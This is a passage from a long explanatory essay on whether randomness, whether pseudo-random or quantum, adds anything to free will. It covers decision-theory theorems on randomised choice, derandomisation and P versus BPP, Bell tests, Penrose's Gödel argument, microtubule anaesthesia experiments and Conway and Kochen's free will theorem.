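Sanchis says that the quality of the random draw is of secondary importance and that an ordinary computer program can make it. Dennett concluded the same about his own model, but called this embarrassing because he had built the model to please libertarians. The model needs only considerations that arrive without a pattern, which a pseudo-random generator can supply. Jones could weigh the points that occur to her just as well if they depended on what she had for breakfast. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, Taylor and Dennett conclude that adding indeterminism to a universe would add no worthwhile possibilities or opportunities. For them, the pseudo-random and quantum copies of the route planner are equally good models of an agent.

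Kane cannot accept this. If a pseudo-random generator settled the businesswoman's struggle, its rule and seed would have been in place before she chose, with causes going back to before her birth. She would not be the ultimate originator of anything, and for the same reason she would lack ultimate control in Mele's sense. This is the consequence argument applied to the generator. Agent causation also requires that earlier events do not fix the choice, but a quantum device alone would not be enough, because the agent must cause the choice.

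Balaguer's account requires more than true chance. Suppose somebody measures the spins of a thousand particles today and writes the results in a notebook, and Ralph's brain uses the next entry whenever he is torn. The results are truly random, but by the time he orders his pie, an entry unrelated to his reasons has already settled which one he will order. Even measuring the spin a second before he chooses would be too early. The quantum copy of the route planner makes a measurement and then picks the route that the result determines, so it would fail Balaguer's test even if it were conscious and felt torn. Mele's account is less strict about timing. If the measurements happened during Ralph's lifetime, then no earlier state of the world outside him was enough to fix his choice.

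Doyle offers another reason to care whether randomness is quantum or pseudo-random. In The Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge*, he argues that a designer with a big enough computer could work out a pseudo-random rule and alter it, whereas nobody can control quantum events. If Ernie's brain used a pseudo-random generator, Diana could calculate its output thirty years ahead and choose a zygote whose seed would give her the result she wanted. If it used quantum events, she could not be certain of the result, but she could still build him to do what she wanted 999 times in 1,000, and it would be odd if the remaining chance made him free. Escaping Diana's control would also not give Ernie control of himself, since he would escape it just as well if his arms sometimes moved for no reason.

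Kane, like Ekstrom and Franklin, replies that an open future adds to an agent's control. If determinism is true, the businesswoman can exercise her control in only one way, but if it is false, she can exercise it in either of two. Compatibilists will say that a determined agent is already able to do this, in their looser sense of "able". So whether true chance is worth having depends on whether one accepts the consequence argument. Someone who accepts it has a reason to prefer the quantum copy, but only because the past does not fix what that copy will do. Its control over the van is no better than the pseudo-random copy's, and in both copies a draw overrides the ratings on about 400 mornings in 1,000.

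Watching a person could not settle which kind of chance they have, and the same is true of the van. Dennett thought that even a complete map of how the brain deliberates would not clearly reveal whether the source of variety in deliberation was deterministic. Balaguer considers it an open empirical question whether any torn decisions are undetermined in his sense. He adds that our feeling of being free is not evidence either way, because our intuitions are no more likely to reveal facts about subatomic physics than the number of planets around Alpha Centauri.

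## What theorems say randomness adds to problem solving

If the route planner's ratings of 60, 30 and 10 per cent are accurate, its greedy copy takes the quickest route on 60 per cent of mornings. The two copies that draw pick each route with a probability equal to its rating, and each pick is right with that same probability, so they succeed on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46 per cent of mornings. Chance therefore makes this planner worse at finding the quickest route, whatever its effect on the planner's freedom.

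### Why averaging cannot beat the best option

The same is true of any single decision whose odds do not depend on how the decision maker chooses. Suppose the options have expected payoffs u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and so on, where an expected payoff is the average over many repetitions. Picking them at random with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on has an expected payoff of p<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + …, which is a weighted average of the options' payoffs. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so picking at random never does better than the best option, and it does as well only if every option that might be picked is tied for best.

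If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses heads on a random 70 per cent of tosses, to match the coin, is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Guesses from a quantum device would be right no more often than guesses from a list written the day before.

Randomness isn't needed to break ties either. In an old story, a donkey starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. Tossing a coin would save the donkey, but so would a fixed rule, such as always going left.

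Random choice does not help over a long series of decisions either, as long as the decision maker always knows the current situation. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The process is fully observed if the decision maker always knows the present state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may include random choices. Each step of delay usually reduces a reward's value by a fixed proportion.

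Around 1960, Ronald Howard and David Blackwell showed that, with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. No other policy does better, even if it randomises or uses the entire past. This is because each action in a state has a value, equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best that can follow, and choosing randomly between actions gives an average of their values, which cannot exceed the highest.

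For example, a charged delivery robot can work slowly, earn 6 and stay charged, or it can work fast, earn 10 and run flat, then spend the next step recharging and earning nothing. If each step counts for 90 per cent of the one before, always working slowly is worth 60 in total and always working fast is worth about 52.6. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss whenever the battery is charged is worth about 55.2, between the two.

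The theorem still holds when events in the world are random, such as changes in traffic. But it assumes that nothing in the world adapts to the decision maker's policy and that the decision maker knows the current state and the odds of each outcome. Choosing at random can help when one of these assumptions fails.

### Opponents who predict

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One wins if the coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. A player who follows a deterministic rule, however complicated, loses every round to an opponent who has worked it out. A player who shows heads with probability *p* wins each round with a probability of at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, even against an opponent who knows *p* but cannot foresee the draw. That guarantee is largest at *p* = ½, when the player wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does.

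A random choice sometimes works best when it favors one option. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses each night, and a thief tries to rob one but succeeds only if it is unguarded. The large warehouse holds goods worth 3 and the small one goods worth 1. If the guard always watches the large one, the thief can take 1 every night from the small one. If the guard watches the large one with probability ¾ each night, the thief can expect ¼ × 3 = 0.75 from trying the large one and ¾ × 1 = 0.75 from trying the small one. The guard therefore loses less on average by choosing at random.

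John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, extends this result to every two-player game with finitely many options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both sides may randomise, there is a number *v* such that one side can keep its average loss to at most *v*, and the other can guarantee an average gain of at least *v*. In the example, *v* is 0.75, and the thief can secure it by trying the large warehouse with probability 1/4 each night.

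The proof can be pictured by plotting each of the guard's choices as a point, whose two numbers are the loss if the thief tries the large warehouse and the loss if the thief tries the small one. Watching the large warehouse gives (0, 1), and watching the small one gives (3, 0). Choosing between them at random lets the guard reach every point on the line segment joining them, including (0.75, 0.75). If the guard could not get both numbers down to some level, a straight line would separate the points within reach from the points where both numbers are below that level, and the thief could work out from its slope which odds to use.

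This is consistent with the argument about averages. If the thief's odds stay at one in four, both warehouses are equally worth guarding, and choosing between them at random gains nothing. Randomness helps the guard only because the thief would otherwise learn the pattern and exploit it. An animal whose competitor learns its habits is in a similar position. A player who knows the right odds must also choose according to them, and language models often miss the odds that users ask for.

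### Limited memory

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem of the absent-minded driver in 1997. A man driving home late has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The two exits look the same, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1.

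The driver cannot tell the exits apart, so a fixed plan must treat them alike. If he plans to leave at an exit, he leaves at the first and gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. If he instead continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². This is greatest at *p* = ⅔, where it equals 4/3.

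He has to draw afresh at each exit. If he instead tossed a coin once, before setting out, to choose between the two fixed plans, he would get an average of 0 and 1. Fresh draws let him act differently at two exits that look identical to him.

Without a coin, the driver's best plan is to continue, but that plan can also look wrong when he reaches an exit. He may think the exit is equally likely to be the first or the second, in which case leaving seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from continuing. But a driver who acts on this reasoning will leave at the first exit and get nothing.

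Memory would help the driver more than chance does. If the car had a counter that showed how many exits it had passed, a fixed plan would get him home every time and earn 4. A pseudo-random generator in the car would also need a state that changed between exits, so it could count the exits instead.

Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan proved a similar result about learning machines in 1994. In an example like theirs, an agent moves between two rooms that look the same to it. In one room, action A gains 1 and leads to the other room, while action B loses 1 and keeps the agent there. In the other room, the effects are swapped. Each step again counts for 90 per cent of the one before. An agent with no memory that always takes the same action gains at most once and then loses for ever, for a total of −8 at best. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an average total of 0.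 But an agent that remembers only its last action can alternate between A and B, for a total of 10, or 8 if it starts with the wrong one.

An agent that remembers everything it has observed can work out how likely each hidden state is. If it treats those probabilities as its state, the problem is again a fully observed Markov decision process, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

### Exploration

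A learner that does not know each option's odds of success has to try some that look worse, or it may never find out that one of them is better. A common method is to take the option that looks best most of the time and a random one occasionally. The random choices help because they make the learner try a variety of options, and a fixed rule can do that too.

One such rule, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analysed in 2002, adds a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *m*) to each option's average result so far, where *n* is the total number of trials and *m* is the number of trials of that option. Suppose a driver has arrived on time on 60 of 100 mornings by the ring road and on 4 of 10 mornings by the back road. The ring road scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91 and the back road scores 0.40 + 0.97 = 1.37, so under the rule the driver takes the back road next. The back road's bonus shrinks as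 the driver tries it more often. The rule uses no randomness, yet the total loss from trying inferior options grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials.

Chance becomes necessary again if an adversary sets the payoffs. With two options and 10,000 rounds, an adversary who knows a deterministic learner's rule can give 0 to whichever option the learner is about to pick and 1 to the other. The learner earns nothing, while always picking the better option would have earned at least 5,000. Auer and others found a randomising method that falls short of the better option by at most about 310 on average in this case, if the adversary cannot foresee the random draws.

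### Algorithms that toss coins

Turing's case for random search concerned problems with many solutions. Suppose there are a million boxes and half of them contain a prize. Someone who knows the order in which a searcher will open the boxes could arrange the prizes so that the first 500,000 opened are all empty. A searcher who opens boxes at random needs to open about two on average to find a prize, however the prizes are arranged.

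Andrew Yao showed in 1977 that von Neumann's theorem applies to such problems, with one player choosing an algorithm and the other choosing the input on which it does worst. If the prizes are scattered at random, someone who opens the boxes from left to right also needs to open only about two. Searching at random helps only if the prizes were not placed at random.

In ordinary computing, the leading example is identity testing, which means deciding whether two algebraic expressions are always equal. Multiplying them out can take far too long, since the product (1 + x<sub>1</sub>)(1 + x<sub>2</sub>)…(1 + x<sub>50</sub>) expands to more than a million billion terms. Substituting random numbers for the variables and comparing the results is much quicker. If the expressions differ, have degree at most *d*, and each number comes from a list of *N*, the results agree by accident with probability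 at most *d*/*N*. For degree 50 and the numbers from 1 to 5,000, that is at most 1 in 100, and after three independent tests at most 1 in a million. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, contrasts this with the corresponding question about logical formulas, which nobody knows a fast way to answer.

A fixed choice of numbers would not work, because some pair of different expressions will have the same value at those numbers. For example, *x* and 7 are equal when *x* is 7.

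P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the corresponding class for machines that can use random bits and must give the right answer with probability at least ⅔ on every input. The exact figure does not matter much, because taking the majority answer from 101 runs reduces the chance of error to less than 1 in 300. But the definition has to allow some error. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out that if the machine were always right, any bits would work, so it could use all zeros instead.

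Even when a randomized algorithm sometimes errs, one fixed string of bits can replace its random bits for all inputs of a given length. A proof by Google's model Gemini in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) follows the standard argument. If inputs are 10 bits long, there are 1,024 of them. Repeating the algorithm enough times ensures that, for each input, fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the possible random strings give the wrong answer. The strings that fail for at least one input therefore make up less than the whole set, so at least one string gives the right answer for every input. The proof shows that such a string exists, but not how to find it quickly.

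### What a pseudo-random generator must do

A pseudo-random generator offers a practical way to replace the random bits, provided that nobody can tell its output from random bits by any test they could afford to run. Computer scientists call this property computational indistinguishability. *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (2026) states it as an inequality:

|Pr[C(r) = 1] − Pr[C(G(s)) = 1]| < 1/*n*

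*r* is a string of *n* truly random bits, *s* is a random seed and G(*s*) is the string the generator makes from it. C is any test, up to a certain size, that outputs 1 or 0. The inequality requires that no such test output 1 noticeably more often for one kind of string than for the other.

The small multiply-and-add rule from the first section fails badly. Its numbers always alternate between odd and even, so a test that outputs 1 when they alternate always outputs 1. For eight truly random numbers, the test outputs 1 only once in 128 attempts on average.

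A good enough generator removes the need for chance. A randomised algorithm with a fixed input is itself a test, since it takes in bits and outputs yes or no. If no test of that size can tell the generator's strings from random ones, the algorithm must output yes about equally often with either. A deterministic machine can therefore run the algorithm once for every seed and take the majority answer. If the algorithm uses 1,000 random bits and the seed has 20, this takes about a million runs, which is feasible, instead of 2<sup>1,000</sup>.

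In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that such generators exist, and therefore that P = BPP, if some problems are hard enough for circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates built for inputs of one fixed length *n*. Roughly, there must be a problem that a machine can solve in time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, for some constant *c*, but that circuits can solve only if their size also grows exponentially with *n*, for all sufficiently long inputs.

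Their proof builds on an earlier construction by Noam Nisan and Wigderson, which feeds many overlapping pieces of the seed into a hard problem and uses each answer as one bit of output. If some quick test could tell the output from random bits, then some bit of the output could be predicted better than chance from the bits before it. The pieces overlap so little that a small circuit could store the information it needed about those earlier bits. That circuit could then guess answers to the hard problem better than chance, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed how to turn a problem on which every small circuit fails for at least one input into one on which small circuits do hardly better than guessing.

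If randomness let computers solve problems in polynomial time that deterministic machines could not, the assumption would be false. Problems that seem to need exponential effort would then have surprisingly small circuits, at least for infinitely many input lengths.

### Has anyone removed chance from algorithms?

Nobody had proved that P = BPP by late 2026. Identity testing is in BPP, so a proof would provide a deterministic polynomial-time method for it, but *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (November 2026) still treats such a method as a hypothesis. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (October 2026) also assumes that P = BPP.

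Limits on what small circuits can do help to remove randomness from algorithms, but the implication also runs the other way, which is part of the difficulty. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes that results which remove randomness also imply such limits, and these are notoriously hard to prove. For expressions of fixed degree over a fixed finite number system, deterministic polynomial-time tests already exist, and *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* shows that even speeding them up by a polynomial factor would yield new limits on circuits.

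Most researchers expect that P = BPP, though trusted assumptions about how hard problems are sometimes turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted one in October 2026 by finding an unexpectedly fast method for a family of logical puzzles. That method does not refute Impagliazzo and Wigderson's assumption, which requires only that a much larger class contain one hard problem.

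Randomness gives a machine with very little memory a simple way to check whether two junctions in a maze are connected, but it isn't necessary. The machine can wander at random, remembering only a few locations at a time. In a connected maze with 100 junctions and 200 corridors, a random walk visits every junction within 39,600 steps on average. Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, trace this method to 1979 and describe how Omer Reingold found a deterministic one in 2005 that also needs very little memory.

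The maze is one of the problems that a coin-tossing machine can solve with logarithmic memory, enough to hold a fixed number of positions in the input. Nisan found a generator for all such machines in the early 1990s, but trying every seed took more memory than the machines had. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that deterministic machines with logarithmic memory can solve every yes-or-no problem that these coin-tossing machines can. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists this among the main results in a release that settled 372 open problems. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof checker Lean has confirmed the result for both one-sided and two-sided error.

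Deterministic methods caught up with randomised ones on two other problems in the same year. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* a deterministic method for pairing people off with willing partners very quickly on many processors at once. Since the 1980s, methods this fast had needed random bits. He also reported, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that three computer scientists had published a deterministic method in November for finding the cheapest network that links a set of points. Its running time is proportional to the size of the input, which only randomised methods had achieved before.

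### When somebody knows the seed

In games, the seed must also be secret. In 1999 a team at the security company Reliable Software Technologies examined a program that shuffled cards for online poker. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders, but the program took its seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, so it could produce only 86.4 million shuffles. By matching their clock to the server's, the team cut the possibilities to about 200,000. After seeing five cards, they could identify the shuffle and work out every other player's hand.

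A longer, secret seed and a better rule would have prevented this, and so would a quantum device. The quantum device's one advantage is that measurements of particles don't rely on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard, which a generator needs to withstand every opponent with a fast computer. But if an opponent could copy the results before the deal, quantum bits would protect the players no better than the clock did. The players need their opponents to be unable to find out the next card, which is possible even if the past has already fixed it.

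These theorems compare policies only by how often each action follows each situation and the reward it brings, not by whether the choice is up to the person who makes it. The guard who picks each night's warehouse at random would do just as well by following a stranger's spinner with the same odds. The guard has a good reason for watching the large warehouse three nights in four, but no reason for being there tonight rather than tomorrow. So the guard protects the goods better by controlling the odds and giving up control over each night's choice. Hobart and Kane could both accept every proof and still disagree about whether the guard was free.

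## Quantum physics and the claim that it makes minds free

A guard who picks each night's warehouse from a secret pseudo-random list protects the warehouses as well as one who uses a quantum device. People who hope to find room for free will in physics still look to quantum events, because the list fixes the guard's choice in advance, while on the usual view nothing fixes the outcome of a quantum event. That view may be wrong, and even if it is right, perhaps nobody controls an outcome that nothing fixes.

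### Chance in quantum theory

Quantum theory describes a system by its state, which gives a probability to each possible result of a measurement. If a particle has a definite spin along one axis and a physicist measures it along an axis tilted by 60 degrees, there is a 75 per cent chance of finding the spin pointing the same way.

Perhaps particles carry hidden instructions that determine each result, as a seed determines the output of a pseudo-random generator. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test this idea, and physicists later turned his test into a game. Two players who cannot communicate each receive a random 0 or 1 and must answer 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both received 1, in which case their answers must differ.

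If the players agree on instructions beforehand, they will lose in at least one of the four cases. To win in all four, the first player's answer to 0 would have to match both of the second player's answers, so those two answers would have to be the same. But the first player's answer to 1 would have to match one of them and differ from the other, which is impossible. Sharing a list of random numbers only averages over sets of instructions, so the players still win at most 75 per cent of the time.

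Players can do better if each holds one of two entangled particles, which have a joint state that neither has alone. By measuring their particles, they can win about 85 per cent of the time. In 2015 physicists in Delft played the game with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, too far for light to cross during a round, and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80 per cent. Other groups soon got similar results with photons. These experiments exclude any theory in which particles carry their own instructions, no influence travels faster than light, and the instructions are independent of the questions.

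Determinism can survive if we drop one of these conditions. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them, but a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle far away. Results seem random only because nobody can know the exact starting positions. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every possible result happens, each in its own branch of reality. The state of the universe follows a deterministic equation, although an observer sees only one result. Bell tests do not rule out either theory, so they do not show that determinism is false.

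### Quantum events in the brain

Kane and Balaguer both allow that quantum events in the brain may settle some human choices. But much of the dispute has been about a stronger idea, that the brain sustains large superpositions. A superposition is a combination of two states, such as a neuron firing and the same neuron resting. Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys the observable effects of such a combination, a process physicists call decoherence.

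Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a superposition could last in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were both firing and resting, those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once. A collision between any one of them and a water molecule would leave a trace of which side the ion was on, and this would end the superposition. With a million ions, the superposition would last about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, whereas a neuron takes at least 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds to fire. Even if only one ion crossed, it would last only about 10<sup>−14</sup> seconds. Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system rather than a quantum one.

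The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp were also sceptical. In a 2006 essay in *Nature*, they pointed out that brain tissue is warm and strongly coupled to its surroundings, and that neurons communicate through large numbers of ions and molecules.

Decoherence removes the interference between two alternatives, but it does not select one of them. A Geiger counter decoheres almost instantly, but its clicks are still unpredictable. Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, accepts that Tegmark's figures rule out the brain being a quantum computer, but denies that the brain is therefore classical. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, also think Tegmark drew too broad a conclusion. A reply with the same title as his paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), defends a theory of mind that depends on decoherence.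 These replies are right about chance, which Tegmark's calculation does not address.

Chance would matter only if something in the brain amplified it. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes a possible chain of events in which a single photon disturbs a few molecules near a sodium channel, the channel opens, the neuron fires and other neurons follow. Neuroscientists already model these channels as random, but the randomness may come from ordinary heat. Aaronson quotes a remark by Koch, from Balaguer's book, that nobody knew how much of it was quantum.

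Atomic nuclei are better shielded than ions, so the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that entangled phosphorus nuclei help neurons to coordinate. If he is right, calcium with nuclear spin should affect the brain differently from calcium without it. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a test on anaesthetized mice. Removing calcium from the fluid around the brain deepened the anaesthesia, and both kinds of calcium reversed the effect equally well. Xenon isotopes do differ in strength as anaesthetics, but Ma and Wang note that other mechanisms might explain this.

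If quantum events do tip some decisions, the luck objection still applies, since it never depended on where the chance came from.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that human understanding does something no algorithm can do. His argument does not rely on chance, because adding random bits to a computer would not help it do the same. A deterministic machine can try every possible sequence of bits and take the majority answer. Computers can also calculate the probabilities of ordinary quantum theory, though often very slowly, so his argument requires new physics.

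His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931:

1. Suppose that an algorithm, F, captures all the mathematical reasoning that a person accepts.
2. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, one can construct a mathematical sentence, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.
3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.
4. The person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
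5. So the person can see something that F cannot prove, and F does not capture the person's reasoning after all.

The standard reply is that step 4 goes too far. The reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person must know that F is consistent. An algorithm that matched a mathematician's abilities would be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it never produced a contradiction. People are also poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege built a system of logic on principles that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

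Penrose based a later version on our confidence that our own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that anyone who claims to know that their own reasoning is sound runs into a contradiction, whether or not they are a machine, so the contradiction comes from that claim. C. H. Whiteley had earlier illustrated the general problem with a sentence stating that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can assert it, but this does not show that they have a better kind of mind than Lucas.

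Even if Penrose's argument worked, it would not show that anybody is free. A law of nature could determine every event even if no algorithm could compute the results. For example, the next event might depend on whether a certain program ever stops running, which no general method can work out. The future of such a world would be as fixed as in Newton's physics, and the consequence argument would apply to it unchanged.

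### Microtubules and anaesthetics

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the new physics operates in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that support cells and act as tracks for moving material inside them. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction, many units of the protein tubulin enter a superposition together, gravity collapses the superposition, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. The collapse happens after a time t = ħ/E<sub>G</sub>, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational energy of the separated masses.

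Hameroff and Penrose first set the time at 25 milliseconds, to match a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. According to Ma and Wang, this requires about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins, about the number in a few thousand neurons. The later version uses 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds and 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins, about one ten-thousandth of those in the brain.

Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed this in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, but later authors disagree about what the Hameroff group's corrected figure was. Ma and Wang report it as 10<sup>−16</sup> seconds, while Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, reports it as between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds.

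Tegmark's formula can help to settle which figure is more plausible. It makes the decoherence time inversely proportional to the distance between the two positions in the superposition. Tegmark assumed a distance of at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, but the theory requires only about 10<sup>−15</sup> metres, the size of an atomic nucleus. Using the smaller distance lengthens the time to about 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds, which favours the longer figure. But the time is also inversely proportional to the number of charges involved, and a superposition of 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins would involve vastly more than the thousand or so in Tegmark's estimate, which would shorten the time.

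Echternach, who is sympathetic to the theory, acknowledges that nobody has measured the decoherence time in an intact microtubule. He proposes measuring it with ultrafast laser pulses and accepts that a result below 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds would effectively rule out a quantum role for microtubules.

Researchers have so far looked for indirect signs. *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* reports that absorbed light energy spread 6.6 nanometres among the tubes' tryptophans, amino acids that absorb ultraviolet light. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with another, isoflurane. The theory predicts that anaesthetics will disturb quantum effects in microtubules, but *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) cautions that ordinary, classical energy hopping might explain some of these trends. Other experiments found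 that tryptophans fluoresce more efficiently when tubulin assembles into microtubules, which could be a collective quantum effect. But because microtubules also scatter light, *Probing the fluorescence quantum yield of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations* (2026) gives only a range for the efficiency.

The most direct test involves anaesthetizing animals. If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules should delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues repeatedly gave eight rats isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back (*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, 2024). After several sessions with inactive injections, each rat received the stabilizer epothilone B, and the sessions continued. The people timing the rats did not know which injection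 each had received. Seven of the eight rats took longer after the drug, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds.

The drug always came after the inactive injections, so the rats may have become used to the gas. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in later sessions than in early ones. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 seconds of the effect. But when they left out eight outliers, the 95 per cent interval for the effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, most of which tolerance could explain. A group of rats that received only inactive injections on the same schedule would have given a clearer answer.

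An experiment on mice found the opposite effect with a related drug. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, twelve mice received the stabilizer epothilone D every day for two weeks and twelve received salt water. Half of the treated mice lost the righting reflex at an isoflurane concentration of 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for the others, so the drug made them easier to anaesthetize. Paclitaxel, another stabilizer, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetize, at 1.05 per cent instead of 0.98. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, treats the mouse study as a dramatic confirmation that such drugs interact with anaesthesia. But the theory also predicted that stabilizers would make animals harder to anaesthetize, and epothilone D made them easier to anaesthetize.

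Even a consistent delay would not show that the mechanism is quantum. *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* points out that microtubules carry supplies to synapses, so damaged microtubules could impair signalling. In *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity*, Dubey, Datta and colleagues (2026) studied zebrafish larvae that lacked a motor protein that moves cell parts along microtubules. The larvae were more sensitive to two anaesthetics and less sensitive to a sedative, while their sensitivity to ketamine was unchanged. Ordinary transport along microtubules can therefore affect anaesthesia.

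Ma and Wang conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet meets their standards of physical feasibility, philosophical adequacy and testability. Such a theory would mainly be about consciousness, so confirming it would still leave open whether conscious choices are up to the person who makes them.

### The free will theorem

Two Princeton mathematicians seemed to bring free will into physics itself. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, show that if experimenters have a certain freedom, so do elementary particles. They use three premises:

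- **SPIN:** for a certain kind of particle, measuring the square of its spin in three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- **TWIN:** physicists can prepare pairs of these particles that give the same answer when measured in the same direction, however far apart they are.
- **MIN:** if the two measurements are so far apart that no light signal can pass between them, each experimenter can freely choose directions, and neither particle's answer depends on the other experimenter's choice.

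The conclusion is that no function of earlier events gives the particle's answer.

The proof assumes that such a function exists and derives a contradiction. MIN implies that each particle's result could depend only on past facts and on the direction in which its own experimenter measured it. TWIN implies that both particles would have to follow the same rule. That rule would assign a 0 or a 1 to every direction, with exactly one 0 in every set of three perpendicular directions. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved in 1967 that no such rule exists. Any attempt to assign these values to a set of 33 directions chosen by Asher Peres eventually puts 0s on two perpendicular directions.

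Conway and Kochen define a free choice as one that is not a function of what happened earlier. The definition does not involve reasons, goals or preferences, so on the standard reading of quantum mechanics the decay of a radium atom is free in this sense. The theorem therefore shows that if the experimenters' choices are not a function of the past, neither are the particles' responses. *Beyond the Stalemate* (2014) calls the theorem circular because it assumes free will to prove it. But the theorem is conditional, so it is circular only if someone uses it to prove that people are free.

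The proof doesn't need people to choose the directions. Conway and Kochen grant that a computer with a pseudo-random generator could do it, provided that the particles have no access to its program. But they add that somebody would still have to choose the generator freely, since a determinist could say that this choice was fixed from the beginning of time.

*Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates the theorem as a contradiction between determinism, the experimenters' freedom, the independence of each answer from the distant choice, and the results of the experiment. Conway and Kochen conclude that no future theory can make physics deterministic again. But Bohm's theory avoids the contradiction by letting a distant choice affect an answer, and many-worlds avoids it because a measurement there has no single answer.

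Conway and Kochen also deny that the particles' results are merely random. A list of random numbers could exist before the experiment, and the results would then be a function of the past, which the theorem rules out. They are right that a prepared list could not produce these results, just as shared lists could not win Bell's game more than 75 per cent of the time. But this is about how two distant results agree, and it does not show that either particle controls its own. In any one set of three directions, the 0 still has a one-third chance of turning up in each.

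### Unpredictability without probabilities

Aaronson agrees that this kind of chance does not help. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from the decay of atomic nuclei, and asks whether it would lose its free will if somebody replaced the nuclei with a pseudo-random simulation. He thinks that either both versions have free will or neither does.

But he points out that an event can be undetermined without having a known probability. Most people would agree that the last digit of the Dow Jones average has about a 50 percent chance of being even three weeks from now, but there is no such agreement on the chance that humans will contact an alien civilization within 500 years. Economists call the second kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. Programmers have to consider the difference too. A bug triggered only when a random-number generator returns 3456 will rarely matter,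 but one triggered when a user types 3456 might, because users may want that number.

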